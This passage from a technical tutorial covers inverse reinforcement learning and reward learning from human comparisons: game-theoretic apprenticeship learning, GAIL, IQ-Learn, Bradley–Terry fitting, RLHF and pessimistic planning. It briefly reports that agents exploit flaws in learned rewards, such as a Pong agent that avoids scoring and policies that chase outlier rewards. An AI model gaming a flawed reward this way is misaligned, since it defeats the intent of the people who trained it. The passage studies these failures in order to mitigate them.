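The weights mostly make sense, with a positive weight on collisions for the nasty style and a negative one for the nice style. But for a driver who stayed in the middle lane throughout, the weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. She never used either lane, so the recording is no evidence that she dislikes the right lane more.

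### A game against the worst reward

A learner that matches the demonstrator's features also matches her mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee prevents the learner from doing either much worse or much better than the demonstrator. They remove the upper limit by assuming that the analyst knows the sign of each feature's weight. For instance, the analyst may know that speed and avoiding collisions are both good, but not their relative importance. The weights are then non-negative and can be scaled to sum to one.

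This sets up a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a policy, an opponent chooses the weights, and the learner's payoff is its advantage over the demonstrator:

v* = max over μ in M of min over w of w·(φ̄(μ) − φ̄(μ_E)).

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage is smallest. The learner can copy the demonstrator and get zero, so v* is never negative. It is positive if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature.

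The learner's advantages over the traveller are μ₁ − 0.6 for time and μ₂ − 0.3 for money, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the learner's frequencies for routes 1 and 2. Route 3 adds nothing to either, so the learner should never take it. Splitting the traveller's 10% for route 3 equally between the other two routes gives (0.65, 0.35, 0), an advantage of 0.05 on both features. The learner therefore beats her by exactly 0.05 whatever the weights are. Any other split would give one feature a smaller advantage.

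The maximum-entropy policy keeps the trips on route 3 because it reproduces her frequencies. A third option is to take the best route every day under the maximum-entropy reward, which has weights of 1.79 and 1.10. The table shows the return of each policy under three possible sets of true weights.

| Policy | Only time matters | Equal weights | Only money matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
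| Game (0.65, 0.35, 0) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Always route 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Always taking route 1 is much better than following the game's solution if the reward estimate is roughly right, and much worse if it is wrong. Following the game's solution gives up the possible gain in exchange for a guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the traveller takes route 3 for its scenery, dropping that route makes her worse off. Adding scenery as a third feature, with a value of 1 on route 3, brings the game's solution back to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and its value to zero. Syed and Schapire similarly recommend including both a feature and its negative when its sign is in doubt. If the analyst does this for every feature, the value of the game is always zero and the learner matches the demonstrator.

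### Solving the game

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many to list. Syed and Schapire solve it with *multiplicative weights*, Freund and Schapire's method for large games. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights. The algorithm then multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the better this policy does on that feature relative to the demonstrator, so neglected features gain relative weight. For the traveller, each round with route 1 raises the relative weight of money until route 2 becomes the best reply, and later rounds switch between the two routes. The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, which comes close to 65% and 35%.

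The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 100 doubles it. With high probability, the mixture's return under every reward in the class is at least the demonstrator's return plus v* minus ε.

Syed and Schapire compared the multiplicative weights algorithm with the projection procedure in another driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, colliding 1.1 times per second. The projection procedure copied this rate, while multiplicative weights kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection procedure copied her as well, but multiplicative weights produced a driver that kept a medium speed, never collided and never left the road.

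The improvement over the second demonstrator came from the signs of the features. When Syed and Schapire ran the algorithm with no demonstrator, it again drove at medium speed without hitting any cars. If the second demonstrator enjoyed hitting cars, her reward lay outside the class, and the learner did worse than she did by her own standards.

Syed and colleagues later replaced the rounds with one linear program over occupancy measures:

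maximise B over B and μ in M, subject to B ≤ φ̄_i(μ) − φ̄_i(μ_E) for every feature i.

B is the smallest advantage on any feature, so its maximum is v*. The division rule turns the best μ into an ordinary policy, so there is no need to draw from a mixture. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the program took 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95% of the demonstrator's value, while three versions of multiplicative weights took 19, 23 and 39 minutes.

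The linear program can miss improvements when the demonstrator is far from optimal. Syed and colleagues tested three drivers, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. No policy can beat such a driver on her best feature, so B is at most zero, and every policy that matches her on that feature and does no worse on the others solves the program equally well. With randomly chosen true weights, the fast driver scored 8.25 on average, the linear program's policy 8.84 and the multiplicative-weights policy 9.83. The order was the same for the other two drivers. An analyst could break such ties with a second program that holds B at its best value and maximises the average advantage.

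### The minimax swap

The dual of this linear program has a weight w_i for each feature and a value v(s) for each state:

minimise (1−γ) Σ_s ν₀(s) v(s) − w·φ̄(μ_E), subject to v(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a,

with the weights non-negative and summing to one. For a given w, the lowest possible first term is the best return under the reward w·φ. The dual therefore minimises the unregularised suboptimality loss over the rewards in the class. Inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning solve the same problem from opposite sides:

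min over r in R of max over μ in M of ⟨r, μ − μ_E⟩ = max over μ in M of min over r in R of ⟨r, μ − μ_E⟩.

The left side is never smaller than the right, since it is an advantage to choose second. For equality, it is enough that

- M is convex, closed and bounded,
- R is convex, and
- the objective is continuous, concave in μ for each r and convex in r for each μ.

The policy polytope M meets the first condition, and the return meets the last because it is linear in each variable separately. The last condition still holds after subtracting a convex regulariser h̄(μ) or adding a convex penalty on r.

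The traveller's problem shows why both sets have to be convex. If the learner must take the same route every day, its best choice is route 1, which falls 0.3 short when only money matters, so the right side drops to −0.3 while the left stays at 0.05. If instead the reward class contains only "time alone" and "money alone", the right side stays at 0.05 and the left rises to 0.4.

Abbeel and Ng's mixing step uses the same swap. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* observes that in their setting, either some reward weights distinguish the demonstrator from every policy, or one mixture of policies matches the demonstrator under all weights.

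The swap makes the two optimal values equal, but the policy and the reward come with different guarantees. The policy (0.65, 0.35, 0) beats the traveller under every reward in the class. Her loss is smallest under the reward with w = (0.5, 0.5), where it is 0.05. That reward makes routes 1 and 2 equally good, so "always route 1" is among its best policies, yet this policy falls 0.3 short of her if only money matters. A solver given only the reward cannot distinguish the safe policy from the risky one. The policy's guarantee holds only in the environment where the learner solved the game, while a reward can at least be tried in another.

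### Reinforcement learning after regularised IRL

A strictly convex regulariser removes these ties. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy comes out if the analyst fits a reward by maximum-causal-entropy IRL and then trains a policy on it. They allowed any reward at all, but added a convex penalty ψ(r) to prevent overfitting. Let H(μ) = −h̄(μ) be the causal entropy, with τ = 1. (Ho and Ermon write costs instead of rewards, which reverses some signs.) The IRL step solves

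min over r of max over μ in M of ψ(r) + H(μ) + ⟨r, μ − μ_E⟩.

This objective is convex in r and concave in μ, so the order can change:

max over μ in M of H(μ) − max over r of [ ⟨r, μ_E − μ⟩ − ψ(r) ].

The inner maximum is the *convex conjugate* of ψ at the gap μ_E − μ, written ψ*(μ_E − μ). The policy on this side therefore solves

minimise ψ*(μ_E − μ) − H(μ) over μ in M.

If the IRL step has a solution r, then training on this fitted reward gives the same policy. The reward r and the minimising μ form a *saddle point*, where neither can be improved while the other is held fixed, so μ is optimal for r. Entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so μ is the only optimum, and reinforcement learning on r must find it.

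The penalty on rewards thus determines how the learner measures its distance from the demonstrator. The table gives several cases.

| Penalty on the reward | ψ* of the gap in occupancy measures |
|---|---|
| None | Zero for an exact match, infinite otherwise |
| r = w·φ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 | Distance between average features |
| r = w·φ with weights non-negative and summing to one | Largest shortfall on any feature |
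| r between −R and R | R times the sum of absolute differences |
| α times the demonstrator's average of r² | χ² divergence divided by 4α |

The second and third rows are the classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, with entropy added. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists the last two rows, as well as a limit on how quickly the reward can change between nearby states and actions, which gives the Wasserstein distance. In the last row, the χ² divergence is the sum of (μ − μ_E)²/μ_E.

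With no penalty, the learner copies the recorded occupancy measure exactly, so it never does anything that the recordings omit. A penalty relaxes this exact match. Suppose the traveller's rewards must lie between −R and R. The largest and smallest rewards that reproduce her frequencies differ by log 6, or 1.79, so any R of at least 0.90 still gives an exact match. With R = 0.5, the best reward is about (0.5, −0.03, −0.5) and the policy is (0.51, 0.30, 0.19). The learner then acts more randomly than she does, because the reward can't be large enough to offset the entropy term.

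### The adversarial case

Linear features are too coarse for many tasks, and exact matching needs too much data. Ho and Ermon therefore designed a penalty that allows any positive reward and adapts to the recordings. It is the demonstrator's average of

g(r) = r − log(1 − e^(−r)).

This is smallest at r = log 2 and grows without limit as r approaches zero. To find the conjugate, take one state-action pair and substitute D = e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. The expression to maximise becomes

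μ log D + μ_E log(1 − D).

This is the score of a classifier that distinguishes the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, where D is the probability it assigns to a pair coming from the learner. The best classifier sets D = μ/(μ + μ_E). Substituting this and summing over all pairs gives, apart from a constant, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the sum of the KL divergences from μ and from μ_E to their average. This divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal.

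A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a classifier in the same way, hence the name *generative adversarial imitation learning*. The policy and the classifier are both neural networks. Each iteration of the algorithm runs the current policy, takes one gradient step on the classifier using the new and recorded data, and then takes one step on the policy with −log D as the reward. A limit on the KL divergence between successive policies keeps noisy gradients from causing large changes to the policy.

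When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, D is ½ everywhere and the reward is log 2 for every state and action. A perfect run without an entropy term therefore ends with a reward that doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Ho and Ermon set the entropy term to zero on eight of their nine tasks, so their method can be relied on for the policy but not for the final reward.

The demonstrators in these tests were policies trained on known rewards, and each recorded trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and neural-network versions of Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching method and Syed and Schapire's game-based method. The table shows average scores for four simulated robots at the smallest number of recordings tested.

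| Task and recordings | Demonstrator | Cloning | Feature matching | Game | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Ant, 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

On Ant, both linear methods did worse than random actions, which scored −70. Their guarantees cover only rewards that are linear in the chosen features, and Ho and Ermon warn that this class of rewards may contain none that explains the demonstrator's behavior well.

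The adversarial method did badly on Reacher, where a simulated arm must reach a target. With four recordings it scored −67, against −11 for cloning and −43 for random actions. Adding a small entropy term raised its score to −32. The method also needs a lot of simulated experience. Training the humanoid took 75 million state-action pairs generated in simulation, in addition to the 4,000 recorded ones.

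*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls this work perhaps one of the most influential in imitation learning. The minimax argument no longer applies when the policy and the reward are both neural networks, because neither the set of policies nor the set of rewards is convex in the networks' parameters. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, note that such methods do not guarantee the quality of the final policy. Their own method keeps the problem convex by approximating the occupancy measure as a weighted sum of a few fixed functions, and it penalises violations of the flow constraints. The number of steps then depends on the number of functions rather than the number of states, but the result is only as good as the best policy the functions can represent.

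*Lecture 7* (Cevher, 2025) describes later methods with guarantees for problems whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features. One method needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples to reach error ε, as well as a starting policy that already explores well. Another works without such a policy and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

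### Avoiding the inner loop

Adversarial training is often unstable because each network's target moves as the other one learns. Garg and colleagues replace the two networks with one, which represents the soft action values q(s,a). These determine the policy through the softmax, and they also determine the reward. With V(s) = log Σ_a exp(q(s,a)), rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

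Choosing q therefore fixes both a reward and its best policy, so no inner loop has to search for the policy. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in q and has a single maximum when the penalty averages a function of the reward over the demonstrator's data.

Without a penalty on the reward, the objective is

⟨r, μ_E⟩ − (1−γ) Σ_s ν₀(s) V(s),

and the flow constraints turn this into the demonstrator's average of q(s,a) − V(s), which is log π(a|s). Maximising it is just behavioural cloning. The penalty is therefore what makes the transition probabilities matter. A reward that makes the demonstrator's actions likely may have to be very large in some states, and this depends on where her actions lead.

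In practice q is again a neural network, so the concavity holds for the table of values but not for the network's parameters. The method still came close to the demonstrator's performance from one demonstration. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for the adversarial method. On Ant it scored 4,363, compared with 4,700 for the demonstrator and 2,299 for the adversarial method. It adds about 15 lines of code to a standard reinforcement learning program.

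IQ-Learn also returns a more useful reward than the adversarial method does. On Hopper, its reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. But the formula for r contains the transition probabilities, and Garg and colleagues warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics. An agent with a different body or on different ground therefore can't simply reuse them.

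## Fitting a reward to comparisons

An evaluator who compares two finished trips can see where each one led, so the analyst can fit a reward to her answers without knowing the transition probabilities or searching for the best policy. The usual loss is convex in the reward, and when the reward is linear in known features, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Write R(ζ) for the return of a trajectory ζ. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers ζ to ζ′ with probability

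σ(R(ζ) − R(ζ′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is 50% if the returns are equal, 73% if they differ by 1 and 95% if they differ by 3. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

For each comparison, let z be the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the rejected one. The negative log probability of the answer is

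log(1 + e^(−z)),

and the *logistic loss* is the sum of this over all comparisons. Its slope in z is −σ(−z), and its second derivative is σ(z)σ(−z), which is always positive, so the loss is convex in z. The return of a recorded trajectory is linear in r, so z is too, and the loss is convex in r as well.

Now suppose that the reward is θ·φ(s,a) for known features φ. Let x_i be the discounted feature totals of the preferred trajectory in comparison i minus those of the rejected one, so that z_i = θ·x_i. Then

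gradient = −Σ_i σ(−θ·x_i) x_i,

Hessian = Σ_i σ(θ·x_i) σ(−θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

The curvature of the loss in any direction v is Σ_i σ(θ·x_i) σ(−θ·x_i) (v·x_i)², which is never negative, so the loss is convex in θ. Gradient descent moves θ towards the features of the preferred trajectories. Each answer is weighted in the gradient by σ(−θ·x_i), the model's probability of the opposite answer, so an answer counts for more if the current weights made it unlikely.

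*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves that gradient descent on this loss converges exponentially fast for linear rewards. It also proves that if the true reward isn't linear in the features, the trained policy can have a constant extra error that more data doesn't remove. As with demonstrations, the loss is generally not convex in the weights of a neural network.

### The traveller's answers

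Suppose the traveller also compares her three routes in pairs. If she answers many questions about one pair, the gradient is zero when σ(gap) equals the fraction of the time she prefers the first route. The fitted gap in reward is therefore the log odds that she prefers the first route.

| Pair | Prefers the first route | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Routes 1 and 2 | 2/3 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| Routes 1 and 3 | 6/7 | log 6 = 1.79 |
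| Routes 2 and 3 | 3/4 | log 3 = 1.10 |

With route 3's reward set to zero, the weights are w₁ = 1.79 for saving time and w₂ = 1.10 for saving money, the same as those fitted to her demonstrations. The comparisons also provide a check, because the two weights must fit three gaps. They do here, since 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79.

No single reward function can represent cyclic preferences, as Mohri and Zhong (2026) note in *Mind the Gap*. Suppose she preferred route 1 to 2, route 2 to 3 and route 3 to 1, each two-thirds of the time. With equally many questions about each pair, the fitted rewards for all three routes would be equal, and the predicted probability of every answer would be one-half.

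In this example, comparisons are about as informative as demonstrations. After 100 recorded trips, the standard errors are 0.34 for w₁ and 0.37 for w₂. After 100 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, they are 0.37 and 0.34. In longer tasks, a demonstration contains a choice at every step, so it usually provides more information than a comparison.

### Separable data and untested features

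The logistic loss may have no minimum. If some θ ranks the preferred trajectory higher in every comparison, doubling θ doubles every z and lowers the loss, so no finite θ is best. Such data are called *separable*, and small samples often are. For example, the traveller prefers route 1 to route 3 six times in seven on average, so there is a 21% chance that she prefers it in all of ten comparisons. Mohri and Zhong point out that gradient descent then pushes the weights in the direction with the largest margin. The resulting ranking may still be useful, but the sizes of the gaps between rewards depend on when training stops.

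Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² makes the loss strictly convex and gives a single finite estimate. A limit on the length of θ also keeps the weights finite. However, the size of the estimate may then depend mostly on the analyst's choice of λ or the limit. For example, if the traveller prefers route 1 to route 3 in all ten comparisons and the penalty is λ/2 times the squared gap, the fitted gap is 1.63 for λ = 1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.1.

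A different problem arises if the two trajectories in a pair never differ in some feature, for example if both trips always save the same amount of money. The corresponding entry of every x_i is then zero, so the loss doesn't depend on w₂. A penalty sets w₂ to zero, which looks like evidence that the traveller doesn't care about money. A limit on θ allows any value of w₂ within the limit. Neither the penalty nor the limit adds information about w₂, and more comparisons of the same kind don't either.

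Comparisons can also leave combinations of features untested. If the analyst asks only about routes 1 and 2, the answers determine w₁ − w₂ = 0.69 but not the individual weights. With a very small penalty, the fit returns (0.35, −0.35). This reward makes saving money undesirable and ranks route 3 above route 2, although the traveller would choose route 2 over route 3 three times out of four.

When each option has its own reward, the data can determine the rewards only if a chain of comparisons links every option to every other, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. The data then determine all the rewards up to a common constant, so comparing route 1 with route 2 and route 2 with route 3 is enough for all three routes.

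### From pairs to menus

A comparison is a choice from a menu of two. More generally, suppose a person picks her favourite trajectory ζ from a menu C, with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. The log probability of her choice is

R(ζ) − log Σ_{ζ′ in C} exp(R(ζ′)).

The first term is linear in r. The second is concave because it is the negative of a log-sum-exp, which is convex. The log-likelihood is therefore concave in r for any menu.

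When the menu has two options, the expression becomes −log(1 + e^(−z)), the log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model. If the menu instead contains all trajectories that start from the same state, and there is no discounting, the second term is log Z and the expression is the log-likelihood of maximum-entropy IRL. Zhu and colleagues make this connection for deterministic dynamics, where the trajectory depends only on the person's choices.

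A demonstration is therefore a first choice from a very large set of alternatives. Computing the sum over that set requires the soft Bellman equations and a model of the environment, while the sum for a comparison has only two terms. With comparisons, planning is needed only after the fit, to train a policy on the reward.

This shared form also explains why the traveller's demonstrations and comparisons agree. The ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available, so routes 1 and 2 have odds of 2 to 1 with or without route 3. The red bus/blue bus objection is that this property doesn't always hold. If the property fails, the two kinds of data can give different rewards even when the person's preferences are the same.

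Rankings can be modelled the same way. In the *Plackett–Luce model*, a person picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The traveller would rank her routes 1, 2, 3 with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. For InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, OpenAI used a simpler loss that splits each ranking of K responses into K(K−1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both losses lead to the right weights, but that the full ranking likelihood is more precise in large samples. In their simulations with three features, it had a smaller error than the other loss with four options, and the difference was larger with nine.

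### Comparisons at scale

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to neural networks. Earlier researchers had mostly used simpler tasks or hand-made features. The new system ran three processes at once:

- A policy network acted in the environment and learned from the current reward estimate.
- A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one, marked a tie or skipped the pair.
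- A reward network minimised the logistic loss on all the answers so far, with a tie counting as half a vote for each clip.

Most of the evaluators were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per answer.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers computed from the true reward were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on that reward. Answers from people ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except on the Ant robot, where they worked better. The instructions for that task asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped.

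Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. They ran each robotics task and Atari game once with human feedback, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies. An Atari run cost only about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

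"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" averages three reward networks and adjusts an ℓ2 penalty to limit overfitting. It also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because evaluators sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is much better. The probability of an answer then becomes 0.9σ(z) + 0.05, so no single answer can add more than −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. This limits the effect of careless answers, but the loss is no longer convex, since a convex function bounded above on the whole line must be constant.

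Ignoring such errors distorts the reward. If the traveller answered 10% of questions at random, the plain logistic formula would give reward gaps of 0.62, 1.53 and 0.97, instead of 0.69, 1.79 and 1.10. The largest gap shrinks most, and the two smaller gaps no longer sum to it.

One experiment used only comparisons collected at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the goal, and the agent had reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover.

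### Why a well-fitted reward can give a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues analyse this problem for linear rewards. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, θ* the true ones and n the number of comparisons. With high probability,

(1/n) Σ_i ((θ̂ − θ*)·x_i)² ≤ C (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

where d is the number of features, δ is the probability of failure and C depends on how large the rewards can be. The left side is the average squared error in the predicted return gaps, taken over the pairs in the data. It shrinks as the data grow, but it doesn't limit the error for a trajectory unlike any in those pairs.

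For example, suppose the traveller's city opens a fourth route that is 1 unit worse than route 1. The analyst has thousands of comparisons of the old routes but only one comparison of routes 1 and 4. Route 4 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison by luck. If it wins, the fit raises route 4's reward to the limit the analyst has set, and an agent that maximises the reward takes route 4 every day. The average loss is 0.27 per trip, and adding more comparisons of the old routes doesn't reduce it.

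Zhu and colleagues prove that such failures can persist at any sample size. They construct a problem with four options in which maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1. In simulations of this problem, the fitted reward became more accurate on the compared pairs as the number of comparisons grew from 10 to 500, but the policy stayed poor.

Their remedy is to judge each policy by the worst reward that the data leave plausible. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is long in directions that few comparisons tested. The *pessimistic* policy solves

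maximise θ̂·(φ̄(μ) − v) − f ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄(μ) − v)‖ over μ in M,

where φ̄(μ) is the policy's average features, Σ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ, f sets the size of the ellipsoid, λ is a small positive number and v is a reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data for v. The first term is the estimated advantage over the reference point. The second is a penalty for features that the comparisons tested poorly.

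If the transition probabilities are known, pessimistic planning is still a convex problem, because its objective is a linear function of μ minus a norm. It is also a version of Syed and Schapire's game in which the opponent can choose only plausible weights and v replaces the demonstrator's features.

In the example with four routes, route 1 is the reference. Even if route 4 were 2.9 units worse than route 1, it would win a single comparison 5% of the time. One win therefore can't rule out a large disadvantage, and the pessimistic policy stays on route 1. In the four-option problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

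The guarantee requires comparisons that cover the best policy's features, but not those of every policy. If the best policy isn't covered, the pessimistic policy still does nearly as well as any policy that is. However, a cautious agent may pass up a new route that is better.

The ellipsoid isn't available for large neural networks, so engineers use approximations. A common one penalises a trained policy for moving away from its starting policy, and Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis supports this. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead measure distance in the reward network's internal representation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses exploiting flaws in the reward were outliers in this representation. Their penalty on such outliers is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the same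 representation.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The analyst can also reduce the uncertainty by choosing more informative pairs for people to compare. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which the predictions of their three reward networks differed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the geometry of the linear model. They keep a matrix V = λI + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, which records how thoroughly past questions have tested each direction. Each round of their basic algorithm has four steps:

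1. Fit θ̂ by minimising the logistic loss, with a limit on the length of θ.
2. Draw a reward at random from a normal distribution centred on θ̂, with more spread in directions that past questions tested poorly.
3. Find a nearly optimal policy for this reward with a standard reinforcement learning method.
4. Run this policy and the previous one, and ask the evaluator which trajectory is better.

The random draw makes the agent try behaviour whose value is uncertain. Searching directly for the most informative pair of policies would be intractable, even in small problems. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows.

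The constant κ is the largest possible value of 1/(σ(z)σ(−z)). It is large when some pairs of trajectories have very different returns. Nearly everyone gives the same answer about such a pair, so the analyst learns little about the size of the gap. An answer about two trajectories whose returns differ by 5 is about 38 times less informative than an answer about two with equal returns.

A second algorithm needs fewer human comparisons. It collects many pairs of trajectories before requesting any comparisons, then repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of V. This is a greedy form of *D-optimal design*, a standard method for planning experiments. The algorithm stops early if the determinant reaches the value that comparing every collected pair once would give.

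For instance, suppose the traveller has compared routes 1 and 3 ten times and λ = 2. Asking about that pair again would raise the determinant by 8%, asking about routes 2 and 3 by 50%, and asking about routes 1 and 2 by 58%. The analyst should therefore ask about routes 1 and 2.

The number of batches grows only logarithmically with T, and several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the total shortfall is at most a constant factor larger than the basic algorithm's. They can't guarantee fewer questions, because in the worst case any method needs a number of answers proportional to T to keep the total shortfall near √T.

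The experiments used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with ten runs per method and answers generated from the true reward. All versions of the algorithm performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. The version with D-optimal design scored highest and used significantly fewer questions. These results are encouraging, but the test was easy because the simulated evaluator followed the Bradley–Terry model and the task has few features.

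### Do people compare summed reward or regret?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends, and whether the actions in it were good ones. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it ends before the crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

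They propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how much worse the actions were than the best available ones. Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V*(s) be the highest Q* in that state. The regret of a clip is

Σ_t [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t) ],

and the probability of preferring a clip is σ applied to the other clip's regret minus its own. For example, suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two clips of two steps each have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50% split. If one agent moves straight towards the goal, its regret is zero. If the other moves away and has a regret of 4, the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

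Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people in a grid world with deterministic moves. The regret model predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model, and the rewards learned with it tended to lead to better policies. They also prove that unlimited answers generated by regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Answers generated by summed reward don't always do this. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes no answer, but it can change the best policy in a task that may end early, because a bonus on every step gives the agent a reason never to finish.

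The regret model also has weaknesses. It assumes that evaluators can recognise the best action, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than its outcome, so they would prefer not buying a lottery ticket to buying one that wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

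The regret model also lacks two advantages of the usual model. V* is a maximum over policies, so the analyst has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. The loss is also not convex. Suppose an evaluator prefers a clip without mistakes to one in which the agent took an action worth 0 when the alternative was worth u. The regret of the rejected clip is max(0,u). The loss is 0.69 at u = −2, 0.69 at u = 0 and 0.13 at u = 2, so its value at the midpoint is greater than the average of its values at the endpoints, 0.41, which is impossible for a convex function.

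An analyst can keep the problem convex by fitting the *optimal advantage*, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), as if it were the unknown reward. An analyst who fits the usual model does this by accident if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. If the fit is perfect, the same policies remain optimal in the original environment, because the best actions score zero and all others score less. But the advantage depends on where actions lead, so if a shortcut closed, the fitted function would still give a high score to turning towards it.

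The two models agree when moves are deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, because the difference in regret then equals the difference in summed reward. An analyst who can show people such clips therefore doesn't have to choose between the models. The models also agree for single choices such as the traveller's.

### Other convex losses

Any convex function of z gives a loss that is convex in the reward. The *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − z), is zero when the gap in favour of the preferred option is at least 1. A squared loss, (z − 1)², is zero only when the gap is exactly 1. The table shows the rewards each loss gives for the traveller's answers when each pair is compared equally often.

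| Loss | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 2 relative to route 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 | 61% |
| Hinge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Squared | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0 | 61% |

All three rank the routes correctly. The hinge loss discards most of the information about how often she prefers one route to another, and would give the same answer if all three rates were 90%. The choice of loss is an assumption about noise, like the choice of regulariser for demonstrations.

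Mohri and Zhong prove that a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for classes of scoring functions that include neural networks. These functions give nearly equal scores to nearly identical responses, so on a pair of such responses, a function that scores everything as zero has almost the lowest achievable loss, yet it doesn't rank the better response higher. The proof uses data containing only one such pair, and misranking nearly identical responses often does little harm, so the result is more a warning about guarantees than evidence that failures are frequent.

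They solve this by replacing z with z − m, where the margin m is larger for responses that differ more in meaning. They tested this on language models trained directly on comparisons. On the most ambiguous fifth of the test pairs, ranking accuracy was 59% with the plain logistic loss, 65% for a method with a fixed margin and 70% with the adaptive margin. But a margin also exaggerates the gaps. With m = 1, the fitted gap between routes 1 and 2 would rise from 0.69 to 1.20 and no longer measure the strength of her preference.

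Mohri and Zhong also connect these losses to regularised policies. Suppose a policy π maximises expected reward minus β times a Bregman divergence from a reference policy π_ref, where ψ is the convex function that defines the divergence. At the optimum,

r(x,y) = β [∇ψ(π)_y − ∇ψ(π_ref)_y] + λ(x)

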